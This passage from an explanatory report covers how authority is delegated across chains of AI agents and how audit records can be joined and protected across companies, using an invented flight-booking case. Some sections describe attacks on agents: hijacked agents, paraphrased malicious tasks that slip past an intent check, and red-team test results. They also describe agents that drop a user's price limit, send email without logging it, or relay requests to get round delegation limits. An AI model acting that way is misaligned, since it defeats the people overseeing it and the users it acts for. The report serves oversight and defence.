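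None of the four requires the person to sign anything. In AIP's worked example, the root key belongs to "the human's system". Another sample token in the paper has an orchestrator, an agent that directs others, as its root identity, with no mention of a human. HDP accepts an email address or a string that only the issuer can interpret. If the traveller denied having approved the flight, the airline could prove which system had attested to the approval, but would then depend on that system's login records.

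### Size, speed and attack tests

The tokens were small and quick to check when Prakash measured AIP on one computer with an Apple laptop chip. The ranges below cover both the Python and Rust implementations.

| Token | Size | Time to verify | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIP, compact form for a single hop | 356 bytes | 0.049–0.189 ms | 1,000 runs |
| AIP, chain with no delegations yet | 444–520 bytes | 0.110–0.188 ms | 100 runs |
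| AIP, chain with five delegations | 2,196–2,448 bytes | 0.447–0.745 ms | 100 runs |
| HDP, ten hops | About 4–8 kilobytes | Under 2 ms | Estimate without a described test |

AIP adds roughly 380 bytes per hop, so about 20 hops would fit within the usual 8-kilobyte header limit. HDP could exceed that limit at ten hops, because encoding a token for a header makes it about a third larger.

In another test, one agent delegated to another and both called Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over ten runs, AIP added an average of 2.35 milliseconds to a total of 2,749, or 0.086%. The cryptography is therefore unlikely to slow agents down noticeably. The test used a single machine, so it gives little evidence of how AIP performs when fetching keys from other companies or under heavy traffic.

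SentinelAgent takes about 20 milliseconds per hop. About 15 of those are for a language model to compare the new task with the original request. Patil gives no token size.

Prakash also reports that AIP rejected all 600 attempted attacks, but these were six attacks repeated 100 times each, and repetition adds little evidence when software applies fixed rules. The attacks included using a forbidden tool, presenting an expired token and changing a character in a valid one. A plain JWT stopped four of the six. The other two, delegating too many times and leaving the reason for a handover blank, break AIP's own rules, which a plain JWT has no means of enforcing. An agent could satisfy the rule about reasons by writing a single word.

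In Patil's tests, SentinelAgent caught all 150 attacks and blocked none of the 366 harmless requests. But Patil also wrote the benchmark and acknowledges designing each attack category so that one of the system's checks could catch it. Another 45 attacks, from what the paper calls an independent red team, also failed. The paper describes the attacks' different strategies but mentions no outside testers.

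Patil's model checking is somewhat stronger evidence. A program checked 2.7 million possible states of a formal description of the system and found no violation of the six rules that don't depend on judging intent. This supports the design, but the code could still contain a mistake that isn't in the description.

Dalugoda reports no attack tests for HDP. Prakash and Patil each tested their own system, and outside researchers have not yet had a reason to publish unfavorable results.

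### Proof at the fourth hop

*AI Identity* claims that no deployed protocol can prove cryptographically which human authorised which agent to take which action at the third or fourth hop. The word "deployed" matters because a verifier can check four signatures as easily as one, if each delegator signs a statement that names the next recipient and its limits. Prakash published AIP, and Dalugoda published HDP, a month before *AI Identity* appeared. AIP's tests went up to five delegations.

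The new designs don't fully meet any of the claim's three parts, though. Proving which human authorised the ticket would require the traveller to sign the first grant with a key already tied to them. Proving which agents took part would require each agent to have its own key, which HDP 0.1 doesn't provide and AIP provides only if services check it. Proving which action the traveller authorised would require their grant to be linked to one particular order. A token for booking economy flights shows that a purchase was allowed, but the last agent would also have to sign the order itself. AIP's closing block comes close, with a hash of the result, but it is optional.

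Engineers could build all this from existing parts, but according to *AI Identity*, companies lack a shared vocabulary for comparing permissions. AIP avoids this problem for simple limits by prescribing the exact form of four rules, which cover tools, budget, depth and time, but this helps only between companies that adopt it.

The review still seems right about deployment. Prakash states that AIP has not been used in production with real traffic. HDP has a public software library and an individual IETF draft, but Dalugoda describes no deployment. Dalugoda also cites the *2025 AI Agent Index*, which found that only one of 30 deployed agent systems, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically. Surapani and colleagues, whose review covers 89 sources up to mid-2026, found few documented deployments in which people could reliably trace an agent's actions to a human, keep those actions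 within what that human delegated, and contest them afterwards.

Biscuit itself is more mature. It became an Eclipse Foundation project in 2025 and has libraries in several programming languages. But an airline would still need agents' keys to check, and a reason to ask for them.

### A valid chain for the wrong ticket

Even if all of this works, attenuation only guarantees that no agent gains authority it didn't receive. An agent can still misunderstand the task. Suppose the traveller signed a grant for "a cheap flight, at most 400 euros" and TripHelper passed on a token for any economy flight, without the price limit. The airline would still enforce the limit if the root grant contained it as a rule that software can check. As with signed OAuth records, a limit that was only in a message would have no effect on the sale.

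The same is true when an attacker causes the mistake. In an example from *AI Identity*, a hijacked agent copies sensitive data from a database it is authorized to read, and a cryptographic proof of its permission would still be valid. Dalugoda concedes that HDP can't detect when an agent adds a genuine hop with a misleading summary. AIP's closing block would show that nobody had altered the result since the agent signed it, but by default the agent reports on its own work.

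SentinelAgent is the only one of the four that tries to check whether a task still matches the request. It looks for suspicious words, then has a small language model judge whether the new task contradicts the original one. The off-the-shelf model caught 1.7% of malicious tasks, and further training on 190 government examples raised this to 88.3%. When attackers carefully paraphrased their intentions, the check caught only 3 of 23 (13%).

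The perfect benchmark score doesn't make up for this, because the system scored just as well with the intent check switched off. Its other checks compare each call with a list of permitted web addresses and each answer with a list of permitted types. They would let the 1,900-euro purchase through if the agent were allowed to use the booking address and return a ticket.

Some tasks can't be judged from their wording. Patil gives the example of an agent told to summarise patterns in denied benefit claims. The purpose could be to find wrongful denials or to find ways of denying more claims. An investigator would need the surrounding messages to tell which, and even those might not be enough.

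### Cancelling a token that works offline

Verifying a token offline doesn't show whether the principal has since withdrawn the authority. If the traveller cancels at 10:10, the airline will accept the macaroon until 11:00 unless someone notifies it. Most of these designs rely on expiry because it limits the damage without any communication. AIP recommends lifetimes of under an hour. HDP's default is 24 hours, although Dalugoda advises using minutes where security matters more. HDP also ties a token to one session, so a thief can't use it in another.

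As with OAuth tokens, short lifetimes mean frequent renewals during long tasks. An agent could instead receive a longer-lived token and give its subagents shorter-lived ones, but then a thief who stole the agent's token would have more time to use it.

Birgisson and colleagues list three ways to revoke authority besides short lifetimes. The service can demand recent proof that the token is still valid, consult an outside record such as a list of revoked tokens, or require the holder to collect several fresh credentials. With a third-party caveat, for example, the airline could require a revocation service's confirmation that is no more than a minute old. Biscuit gives every block a revocation identifier. If the airline revokes the identifier of the block that TripHelper added, it rejects TripHelper's token and every token derived from it, since they all contain that block.

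All of these bring back some of the communication that the tokens were meant to avoid. AIP lets an agent publish the address of a revocation list, but neither of its implementations enforces checks against one. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes invalidating tokens throughout a chain as soon as an agent's reputation drops or its behaviour looks suspicious. A service that verifies tokens purely offline could not comply.

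SentinelAgent's central service makes cancellation simpler because revoking a token also revokes every descendant. Agents must ask the service before each high-risk action, such as deleting records, but check only at intervals for medium-risk ones. Low-risk actions go ahead and auditors review them later. Patil found that the service took 0.009 milliseconds to update its own records when revoking a chain of two tokens, but an agent taking medium-risk actions could continue until its next check. Like an OAuth authorisation server, the service is a single point of trust. Patil simulated a version in which two of three copies must sign, and it kept working when one copy crashed or produced false signatures.

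A fresh check just before payment is worth the delay when the traveller can't reverse the purchase, but token expiry is enough for a price search.

### Limits on the number of hops

AIP permits three delegations by default, and HDP lets the issuer set a maximum. Karp, who has worked on capability security for decades, argues in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* (2026) that such limits make systems less secure and damage the record of who did what.

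In Karp's example, a user has permission to query and update a database but has reached the maximum delegation depth. They want to run a query with a program they only half trust. Ideally, they would give the program a token that only allows queries, but the limit prevents another delegation. So they hand over their own credential, and the program can now change the database in their name. The log can't show which of them made a request, because both use the same credential. Even if the system also prevents credential sharing, the user can still submit the program's requests themselves.

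Karp adds that whoever sets the limit has to guess how other companies work. A maximum of three hops may suit the agency now but break its service when it adds a security check that needs a fourth. Karp would replace the ban with a request not to delegate, or to delegate only under a stated policy. People who needed an exception could give a reason, which the system would log. Biscuit's sealed tokens, which nobody can narrow further, raise the same problem as a depth limit.

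The argument is based on Karp's consulting experience, and Karp gives no figures for how often people evade such limits. It also applies only partly to software agents. An operator can keep an agent's secret key in a separate program, so the agent can use the key but not hand it over. The agent could still relay another agent's requests, and it might do so without intending to evade a rule, simply because that was the easiest way to finish the task.

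There is still a reasonable case for limiting delegation depth. Instructions can get lost at each hop, and shorter chains are easier for a person to review. A limit also bounds the size of the token and prevents a faulty agent from starting an endless chain of delegation. But it doesn't bound the number of agents. The lead agent in Anthropic's Fermat experiment could have directed all 999 helpers at a depth of one.

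When an agent reaches a limit, the system could also ask the person for approval instead of refusing. If a task runs out of hops, HDP allows a new token that refers to the old one, so the person can approve the extension and the record stays connected. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes points in a chain at which an agent must either accept liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human for new authority. Karp's logged exception seems enough for actions that only read data, but asking again is safer for payments, provided people don't get so many requests that they approve them without reading.

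Neither approach can count a hop that isn't recorded in a token. If the agency's agent relays orders for an undeclared subcontractor, the airline will receive a valid token that lists the agency as the last party. Only the agency's own records might show the subcontractor's part in the booking.

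## Joining records when the chain crosses companies

Inside one company, an engineer who suspects a gap in the records can search every log and question the team that runs the agent. TripHelper's deployer can't do that at the agency, and depends on what the agency agrees to hand over or is legally required to.

This secrecy is deliberate. The Agent2Agent (A2A) specification is an open standard for passing tasks between agents run by different companies. One of its principles is "opaque execution", which means agents cooperate without sharing their plans, reasoning or tools. This protects the agency's business methods, but it also hides why its agent chose a fare of 1,900 euros.

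The companies may never have agreed on what to log. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), an Internet-Draft, notes that two organisations generally have no existing agreement specific to an interaction between their agents. Their logs may use different names for the same event, and nobody has settled who must produce which records in a dispute.

The companies' clocks can also be out of sync. A2A requires timestamps in universal time, which prevents confusion over time zones, and recommends millisecond precision. Neither corrects an inaccurate clock, so if the agency's clock runs 30 seconds slow, its log may show a request arriving before TripHelper sent it.

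Companies also delete records on different schedules. A2A lets agents purge finished tasks and discard old conversations. If TripHelper's deployer keeps records for 30 days and the traveller complains after 60, the remaining records start at the agency. Different legal duties can widen such gaps. A2A's older security guidance mentions privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR, while Kühlewind and Birkholz cite rules on company accounts and payments that require attributable, auditable transactions. So one company may have reason to delete a traveller's data while another in the chain has reason to keep the payment record.

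### A2A: identifiers for one hop at a time

When TripHelper sends its booking request over A2A, it gives the message an identifier. The agency's agent normally replies with a task identifier it generated, because callers can't choose a new task's identifier. When the agency's agent then contacts the airline, it creates another message identifier, and the airline's agent creates another task identifier.

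TripHelper's deployer and the agency therefore share two identifiers, and so do the agency and the airline. But nothing in the basic exchange directly connects TripHelper's log to the airline's. Only the agency's records can show that its task for TripHelper led to its order at the airline.

A2A also has a context identifier, which groups the tasks and messages of one conversation. In principle, agents could pass the same value down the whole chain. An agent that can't accept a caller's context identifier must reject the request rather than substitute its own. But the specification advises callers not to supply one unless they know how the receiving agent will treat it. A conversation can also cover several grants, so the context identifier has the same weakness as a session number.

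A2A messages have no dedicated field for the original principal. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, which lists the contents of A2A messages, includes a role called "user", which an investigator could easily mistake for the traveller, but it only means that the message came from the calling program. A2A leaves identity to the credentials sent with the request, which may identify a person, a program or both. The airline learns about the traveller only if the agents preserve that information in a token or put it in the message.

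Companies can add a delegation identifier through an A2A extension, but only the receiving side can make it compulsory. The agency can mark the extension as required in its agent card, the public description of its agent, and reject callers that don't support it. If TripHelper requests an extension that the agency's agent doesn't support, that agent should normally ignore the extension and continue without it. TripHelper's software would have to check the card beforehand and choose another agency if the extension isn't listed.

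A2A's guidance recommends passing on W3C trace headers. Aion publishes an extension that standardises this, but servers that follow it match their data in shared logging systems and don't return trace information in replies. That suits teams that already share a logging system, which a booking agency and an airline probably don't.

A caller can at least retrieve a task later, along with its recent messages. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that A2A 1.0 requires servers to check authorisation on every such request and return only what that caller may see. TripHelper could retrieve its task at the agency but not the agency's task at the airline. A2A also recommends that servers return the same error whether a task doesn't exist or the caller may not see it. An outside investigator who had the airline's task identifier couldn't tell from the error whether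 the airline had deleted the record or was withholding it.

### MCP: requests that stand alone

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data sources. An airline could use it to offer its booking system as a tool for other companies' agents.

In the version dated 28 July 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires servers to process each request without relying on earlier ones. The Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog accordingly lists sessions and the header that identified them as removed. Investigators lose a rough way of grouping calls, although a session never corresponded reliably to a grant. A server that needs continuity can create its own label. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog gives the example of a "basket_id", which the agent sends back with later calls. Such a label could connect a fare search to a purchase in the airline's log, but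 TripHelper's deployer cannot use it unless somebody passes it back to them.

MCP's request identifiers are poor substitutes. A client only has to avoid reusing the identifier of a request that is still awaiting an answer, so it may use the same one again a minute later. If a connection breaks during a reply, the client must repeat the request under a new identifier. The airline could then receive two booking orders for one intended purchase, and the request identifiers would not show that the second was a retry.

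Each request should also include the client's name and version. The client supplies these, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) doesn't verify them, and the specification warns against relying on them for security. Three further optional fields can carry W3C trace information. An official MCP proposal standardised their names because some toolkits already used them.

A request's credentials determine whether it identifies the traveller. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional, but a server that uses it may accept only tokens issued for itself and must not pass on any others. A server that calls another company therefore needs a new credential, and if it uses its own, its request won't identify the traveller. According to tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026), a personal blog post, developers had an open request in May for MCP to support exchanging tokens on a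 user's behalf.

### AP2: the traveller signs the limit

Google's payment protocol for agents, AP2, comes closest to carrying the traveller's own instruction. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes signed documents, called mandates, that authorise purchases. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, and a payment mandate covers how it pays.

If the traveller won't be present for the purchase, they first sign open mandates, which set conditions without naming a particular ticket. They sign on a "trusted surface", such as a confirmation screen, which must run ordinary code and not a language model. The mandates include TripHelper's public key, so another agent can't use them.

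Suppose the conditions include a maximum of 400 euros and the agency offers the business-class ticket. The agency signs its offer, and TripHelper signs closed mandates containing a hash of that offer. The agency must then compare the offer with the traveller's conditions and refuse the sale. The company that provides the payment credential must also check the payment conditions, so the agency shouldn't get paid even if it skips its own check. Both checks would work even if TripHelper had left the limit out of its messages.

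Verifiers may also trust a list of agent providers and accept a provider's signature in place of the user's. The mandate then shows that the provider vouched for the traveller's approval, which is weaker evidence than the traveller's own signature.

AP2 covers a purchase by one shopping agent from one merchant. If the agency sells the ticket and pays the airline from its own account, the traveller's mandates cover only the agency's sale to the traveller. TripHelper could conceivably hand its mandate to the agency's agent, which would buy from the airline as a second shopping agent, but AP2 version 0.2 leaves delegation between agents out of scope.

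The merchant and the payment processor return signed receipts that contain hashes of the mandates. In a dispute, someone could use the mandates and receipts to check what each party saw. But AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep these documents or how an investigator can obtain them. It suggests that a later version could use the transaction identifier in the payment mandate to retrieve the checkout mandate automatically.

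| Protocol | Identifiers that cross the boundary | Is the original principal included? | Left to the implementer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A 1.0 | Message, task and context identifiers; trace headers recommended | Not in a standard message field; possibly in a token | Linking one hop to the next, audit fields, retention |
| MCP, July 2026 | Request identifier; optional client name and trace fields | Not in a standard request field; possibly in an optional token | Linking calls, passing on the principal, retention |
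| AP2 0.2 | Transaction identifier, agent's public key, hashes of the offer and mandates | Yes, through the user's signature or an agent provider's | Delegation between agents, retention, retrieval |

### A context for the whole chain

The IETF draft by Kühlewind and Birkholz is meant to fill the gap between hops. Each participant would record its own behaviour, and agents would pass along an audit context, a small set of identifiers for joining the records later. The draft defines four types of record.

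| Record type | Contents |
|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, answers, approvals and refusals, as well as conversations between agents |
| Action | A call to a tool or service, recorded where it took effect |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, with its scope and limits |
| Authorisation transition | A change in permission, such as a new approval, a narrower scope, revocation or expiry |

For actions, the service should record the request as it arrived, not as the agent reported it. The airline's record would then show what the agency's agent ordered, even if the agent told its own operator something different.

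The audit context could travel in a token or in six proposed HTTP headers. On the agency's request to the airline, the headers might look like this:

| Proposed header | Purpose | Value in the flight example |
|---|---|---|
| Audit-Trace-ID | Identifies the whole workflow | trip-881 |
| Audit-Parent-ID | Points to the preceding record | A4 |
| Audit-Actor | Names the current actor | Agency's agent |
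| Audit-On-Behalf-Of | Names the party it acts for | Traveller or TripHelper |
| Audit-Delegation-Chain | Lists the parties so far | Traveller, TripHelper, agency's agent |
| Audit-Auth-State | Refers to the current state of authorisation | The latest authorisation record |

The fourth value is uncertain because the draft describes the party it identifies only as "upstream". In the draft's sample record, a user instructs a single agent, so the original principal and the previous party are the same. In a longer chain they differ, so two companies could fill in the field in different ways. The list in the fifth header avoids this ambiguity if it always starts with the original principal.

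None of the headers contains the instruction or the 400-euro limit. An auditor can use them to find which records belong together, but then has to read those records. The context also has no separate delegation identifier like the one Mishra and Sharad propose. The authorisation reference could serve as one if it pointed to one particular grant. But the sample action record contains only a scope and an expiry time, which two different grants could share. Kühlewind and Birkholz do plan to tie each action to the token that authorised it.

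### Two versions of the same chain

Kühlewind and Birkholz call the list in the header a tracing chain. It is short and easy to copy into a log, but any program along the way could alter it. A separate cryptographic chain stays in the token's nested OAuth actor claims, and changing that chain would invalidate the token's signature.

Keeping both chains can expose a flattened token. If the agency's agent obtains a token in the agency's own name, the cryptographic chain begins with the agency, while the tracing chain can still list the traveller and TripHelper. The airline can't treat that list as proof, but an auditor who sees the mismatch has reason to ask the agency which incoming request led to the purchase. Kühlewind and Birkholz want a procedure for reconciling the chains but have not yet specified one.

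Records can disagree even when nobody has tampered with them. The agency may legitimately pay from its own account, or it may replace earlier names in the tracing chain with an opaque label for privacy. An auditor would need the agency's records to tell these cases from one in which an agent dropped the names by mistake.

### A permission that arrives too late

Authorisation transition records should let an auditor reconstruct which permissions were in force at any moment. The draft's samples show how much this depends on clocks. In one record, an agent creates a calendar event at 10:00, but in another from the same workflow, the user approval that changes the calendar permission from read-only to read and write is timed at 10:02.

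Read together, the samples show the agent writing to the calendar two minutes before it had permission. They only illustrate the format, and Kühlewind and Birkholz probably didn't intend them as a consistent history. If real records showed this, an auditor would have to find out whether the agent had acted too early, another grant was missing or one clock was wrong.

Parent identifiers can show the order of some events without clocks, because a reply must follow the request it answers. They don't help here, since the two sample records point to different interactions. The draft has no rule for reconciling clocks. Companies could reduce the problem by recording how far off each clock might be, and by citing the approval in the record of any action that needed one.

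### Where "cheap" disappeared

The nine invented records below follow the booking through all three companies and share the same Audit-Trace-ID. They omit the price-search subagent because it never contacted another company.

| Record | Kept by | Type | Parent | Time | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | TripHelper's deployer | Interaction | None | 10:00:05 | The traveller asks for "a cheap flight to Lisbon on Tuesday, at most 400 euros" |
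| T2 | TripHelper's deployer | Delegation | T1 | 10:02:10 | The agency's agent may book one flight for at most 400 euros |
| T3 | TripHelper's deployer | Interaction | T2 | 10:02:11 | TripHelper sends "Cheap flight to Lisbon on Tuesday, at most 400 euros" |
| A1 | Agency | Interaction | T3 | 10:01:42 | The agency's agent receives the same text |
| A2 | Agency | Action | A1 | 10:01:50 | A fare search finds nothing under 400 euros |
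| A3 | Agency | Delegation | A2 | 10:01:55 | The airline's agent may issue one ticket, with no price limit |
| A4 | Agency | Interaction | A3 | 10:01:56 | The agency's agent sends "One seat to Lisbon on Tuesday, any class" |
| L1 | Airline | Interaction | A4 | 10:02:27 | The airline's agent receives the same text |
| L2 | Airline | Action | L1 | 10:02:31 | The airline issues a non-cancellable business-class ticket for 1,900 euros |

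Sorting these records by time would put the agency's order before TripHelper's request, because the agency's clock is 30 seconds slow. The parent identifiers give the correct order.

An investigator can then compare the messages. The traveller's request and TripHelper's message both contain the word "cheap" and the limit, and the agency received exactly what TripHelper sent. The agency's order to the airline contains neither the word nor the limit. The instruction therefore changed inside the agency, between A1 and A4, so the faulty hop is the one from the agency to the airline.

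The delegation records support this, since T2 contains a price limit and A3 doesn't. A2 suggests that the agency's agent dropped the limit because it found nothing within the budget. The airline's agent sold what the order allowed.

The comparison works only because each company recorded the words it received or sent, not just their hashes. The draft's sample action and delegation records don't include the wording of an instruction. Kühlewind and Birkholz name a separate draft format, Verifiable Agent Conversations, as the main candidate for conversations.

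### When one company's records are missing

Losing one company's records doesn't necessarily leave the dispute unresolved.

| Missing records | What the others still show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| TripHelper's | The agency received a 400-euro limit and then ordered a seat in any class | Whether the traveller had asked for anything else, and how they approved the booking |
| The agency's | TripHelper sent the limit, and the order that reached the airline didn't have it | Who removed the limit, and why |
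| The airline's | The agency ordered a seat in any class without a price limit | What the airline's agent received, and whether it had cheaper seats |

Without the agency's records, the investigator can still tell from T3 and L1 that the limit was removed somewhere between TripHelper and the airline. The agency's agent may have removed it, or may have passed the task to a subcontractor that did. L1 also names A4 as its parent, so the investigator knows that at least one record is missing and can ask the agency for it by its identifier.

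The shared trace identifier makes this possible. With only A2A's task and message identifiers, T3 and L1 would have no identifier in common. An investigator could probably still match them by the passenger's name, route and time. If an agent had instead made an anonymous database query, matching the records would be much harder, especially if thousands of similar queries arrived in the same minute.

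The inference also depends on the neighbouring companies being honest. TripHelper's deployer could add the limit to T3 after the traveller complained, and an agency that had kept no records would find it hard to prove that the limit wasn't there originally. Keeping records therefore protects the agency as well as the traveller.

One option in the draft is for each agent to run its own record store and send copies of its records to the store of the agent it is dealing with, over their existing connection. If the agency had sent A1 and A4 to TripHelper's deployer, those records would survive a deletion at the agency. However, the agency would have to reveal more of its business, and Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that this arrangement places more trust in the agents' operators than an independent store would.

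### What the draft cannot fix

Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture doesn't solve the problem of a hostile service that refuses to record what happened at its boundary. In the flight case, the traveller would still have a ticket and a card charge, and the agency would have its order. If a database released a customer list without recording it, there might be no such evidence. The only record would then be the calling agent's log, and that agent might be the one under investigation.

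They also exclude collusion among the operators of all the roles. If all three companies and the operator of the record store agreed to erase the 400-euro limit, consistent identifiers would only make the false account easier to follow. If only some of them colluded, the records would conflict. For example, the agency and the airline could both claim that no limit ever reached the agency, but TripHelper's record would contradict them. The auditor would then need evidence beyond the companies' word, such as the attestations and outside registers that the draft makes optional.

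The architecture also doesn't address the alignment of the model inside an agent. Complete and accurate records could show that the agency's agent ignored the limit, but they wouldn't have prevented it from doing so. Kühlewind and Birkholz intend their records for later investigation and leave their use in live enforcement out of scope.

### Cookies and API keys in the middle of a chain

Many services that agents use don't issue OAuth tokens. TripHelper might book through an ordinary website using the cookie from the traveller's login, and the website would then log the purchase as the traveller's own. A2A also permits API keys and passwords, so two agents that follow the standard can still connect without OAuth.

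Sweeney (2026) raised this problem on the OAuth mailing list in May. Sweeney is building a product for delegating credentials, and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but describes a common case in which a consumer authorises an agent to buy from many online shops, some of which recognise only a session cookie. Sweeney asked for a receipt tied to the content of an action, whatever login method the shop uses, and for guidance on joining chains when some hops use cookies, API keys or custom session tokens.

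Kühlewind (2026) replied that composing chains of delegated authority was out of scope, but agreed that the auditing architecture should also work with other authorisation methods. The September draft still bases authority and delegation on OAuth. Its headers and standalone records don't need an OAuth token, but a shop that doesn't recognise them will probably ignore them. Under the draft, services should also tie each record to the agent's workload credential, which an agent using the traveller's cookie may never present.

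TripHelper's deployer can still preserve part of the link by recording the grant, the login method, the exact order and the order number that the shop returns. The shop's log will contain the same number, so an investigator can match the two records and see which purchase TripHelper reported making. The match doesn't independently prove that an agent submitted the order, since the traveller could have used the same cookie. This method also won't work for an action that returns no number or other distinctive result.

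A similar method works for API keys if each agent has its own. If the whole agency shares one key, the airline can trace the order only to the agency, and the rest of the trail has to come from the agency's log.

### The AUDIT session

Kühlewind announced the first version of the draft on 19 May 2026 and asked whether the IETF was the right place for the work. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) then sought to form a working group by requesting a "birds of a feather" session, where IETF participants discuss a possible new area of work. Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft supported the request, and about 100 people were expected to attend.

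The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July without giving a reason, according to the request's official history. It later planned a 90-minute session for its November meeting in San Francisco. The agenda includes 15 minutes for use cases and 30 for an open discussion of the scope and charter, and it rules out presentations of particular solutions. It doesn't show whether the session went ahead as planned or whether participants supported a working group.

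The charter proposed in May would have the group define record formats and protocol extensions and give advice on deployment. It leaves auditing policies and compliance rules to others, so even a finished standard would not require the agency to keep its records for any set period or give them to the traveller. Until there is a standard, companies that want to join their logs have to agree on the identifiers among themselves.

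## Protecting the records and limiting what they reveal

Shared identifiers help only if the records they link are reliable. The agency could agree with the airline on every field and still delete the 400-euro limit from its own log a week later. Detecting the deletion depends on who wrote the record and whether anyone outside the agency holds a copy or hash of it.

### Who writes the record

An agent's own log is weak evidence because whatever made the agent go wrong can also distort the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the invented example of a firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. For emails with attachments, the firm's policy requires a person to approve an authorisation-server grant that names the recipient and the attachment. The agent, the server and the mail gateway each keep a log.

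For one email, the three logs agree. The server recorded a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the same attachment to the same address four seconds later. For another email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm in the chat window, but the server has no grant for it. An auditor who had only the agent's log might mistake that click for an approval.

The gateway's log matters even more when the agent sends an email without logging it. The agent's log is unchanged, so an auditor can find the email only by checking each delivery at the gateway against that log. Zhao recommends that the gateway also record which program sent each email. Without that record, an auditor could not tell whether an unmatched delivery came from the agent or an employee.

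However, all three logs belong to the same firm. They can expose a faulty agent, but the firm could edit all of them if it wanted to hide something.

*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) describes a system in which the deployer's runtime, rather than the agent, does the recording and signs a hash of each output on release. The agent never holds the key, so a hijacked model can send a harmful message but can't falsify the record of it. In a test of 30 tasks, tasks averaged 813.1 milliseconds with these signed hashes and signed handovers, and 770.8 without them, a difference of 5.5%. The design depends on the runtime recording outputs faithfully, and the deployer controls the runtime.

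A separate service can also sit between the agent and the sites it uses. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes a service that approves or blocks each action, with both the service and the agent signing a receipt for the decision. The receipt records why the service allowed an action, but not what the site then did.

In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes having the called service write the record. In the protocol, Sello, the token contains the public encryption key of the agent's owner. If TripHelper bought directly from the airline, the airline would check the token and write a receipt with the action, the result, the time, and hashes of the request and reply. It would encrypt the receipt so only the traveller could read it, then sign it and post it to a public log. The traveller would find it by searching for a hash of the token.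 TripHelper's deployer couldn't forge the receipt without the airline's signing key.

Sello is harder to use across several hops. After a token exchange, the airline receives a new token with a different hash. The traveller would have to get that hash from the agency or the authorisation server. If the new token contained the agency's encryption key, only the agency could read the receipt. Figuera also concedes that services currently have no reason to issue receipts, that they could collude with the agent's operator, and that an owner who loses the decryption key can't read any past receipts.

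| Recorder | What it sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its instructions, stated reasons and requests | An error or attack can change the log along with the behaviour |
| The operator's runtime | What the agent receives and sends | The operator can alter it |
| A gateway | Requests that pass through it | It misses other routes, and often belongs to the operator |
| The called service | The request as it arrived, and the result | It doesn't see why the agent made the request, and may refuse to record it |
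| An independent party | What the others submit | It can't tell whether they left something out |

### Records kept by the agents themselves

Kühlewind and Birkholz write that an agent that records its own activity can produce useful telemetry but can't give a third party evidence that the agent's side cannot later deny. They describe an option in which neighbouring agents exchange copies of their records, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

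If the agency's and the airline's copies of the order differed, the agency's signature on the original would show which version it had sent. The arrangement adds little between TripHelper and its price-search subagent, because one deployer runs both stores. It also protects a company only against deletions by its immediate neighbours, so if the agency and the airline both went out of business, TripHelper's deployer would have copies from the agency but none from the airline. The draft lets companies combine this method with an external store.

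### Attestation

A signature ties a record to a key, but the agency could have altered the software that uses the key. Attestation is signed evidence about who or what produced a record, and in what software environment. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, describe the general procedure. Applied to the agency's recording software, it could work like this:

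1. A protected part of the agency's server computes a hash of the recording software.
2. It signs the hash with a key that the rest of the server can't read. The result is the evidence.
3. A verifier, ideally at another company, compares the hash with those of approved versions. It also checks the manufacturer's statement that the protected part is genuine.
4. The verifier issues a signed result, such as "approved recorder, version 3.2".
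5. The investigator decides whether that result is good enough for the purpose.

The protected part doesn't have to measure everything itself. The server's built-in startup code can measure the program that loads the operating system, that program can measure the operating system, and the operating system can measure the recorder. Each layer has to measure the next before starting it, because a modified program could hide its changes if it ran first.

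If the agency had installed a recorder that silently removed price limits, the recorder's hash would not match any approved version. But a hash taken when a program starts does not cover what the program reads later. A malicious web page could mislead the agency's agent ten minutes afterwards, and the approved recorder would store the agent's false account as written.

Kühlewind and Birkholz also accept weaker forms of attestation, including an agent's own signed statement. If there is no evidence about the environment, they suggest recording that fact so that an auditor doesn't mistake an unattested record for an attested one.

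### A log with one changed entry

Attestation doesn't prevent the agency from editing a record after the recorder has written it. Companies can make such edits detectable by linking records through hashes. Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, an individual IETF draft with an expiry date of 15 October, gives each record a link computed from four inputs:

```
link = SHA-256(hash of the record, previous link, time, agent identifier)
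```

The first record uses a string of zeros as its previous link. The table shows this for the agency's four flight records, using invented four-character hashes instead of the real 64-character ones. The agency has edited A1 to remove the 400-euro limit.

| Record | Content | Original link | Link after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Request from TripHelper | 7c1e | e05b |
| A2 | Fare search | 93af | 41d8 |
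| A3 | Permission for the airline's agent to issue a ticket | 2b60 | f7c2 |
| A4 | Order to the airline | d814 | 0a9e |

If the agency changes only the text of A1, an auditor who recomputes its link will get e05b, which doesn't match the 7c1e in the log. The agency can avoid this mismatch by recomputing all four links and re-signing the records with its own key. The log is then consistent, and only someone outside the agency who had kept an original link, such as d814, could detect the change. Zhao's invented firm has this weakness because its agent's log has signatures and hash links, but no outsider holds a copy of any link.

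Emirdag also numbers the records, so deleting A2 would leave a gap. According to the draft, a gap can reveal suppression even if an attacker controls the software that captures the records. This works only for records that already have a number. If the software never records an action, the next recorded action takes the next number and no gap appears.

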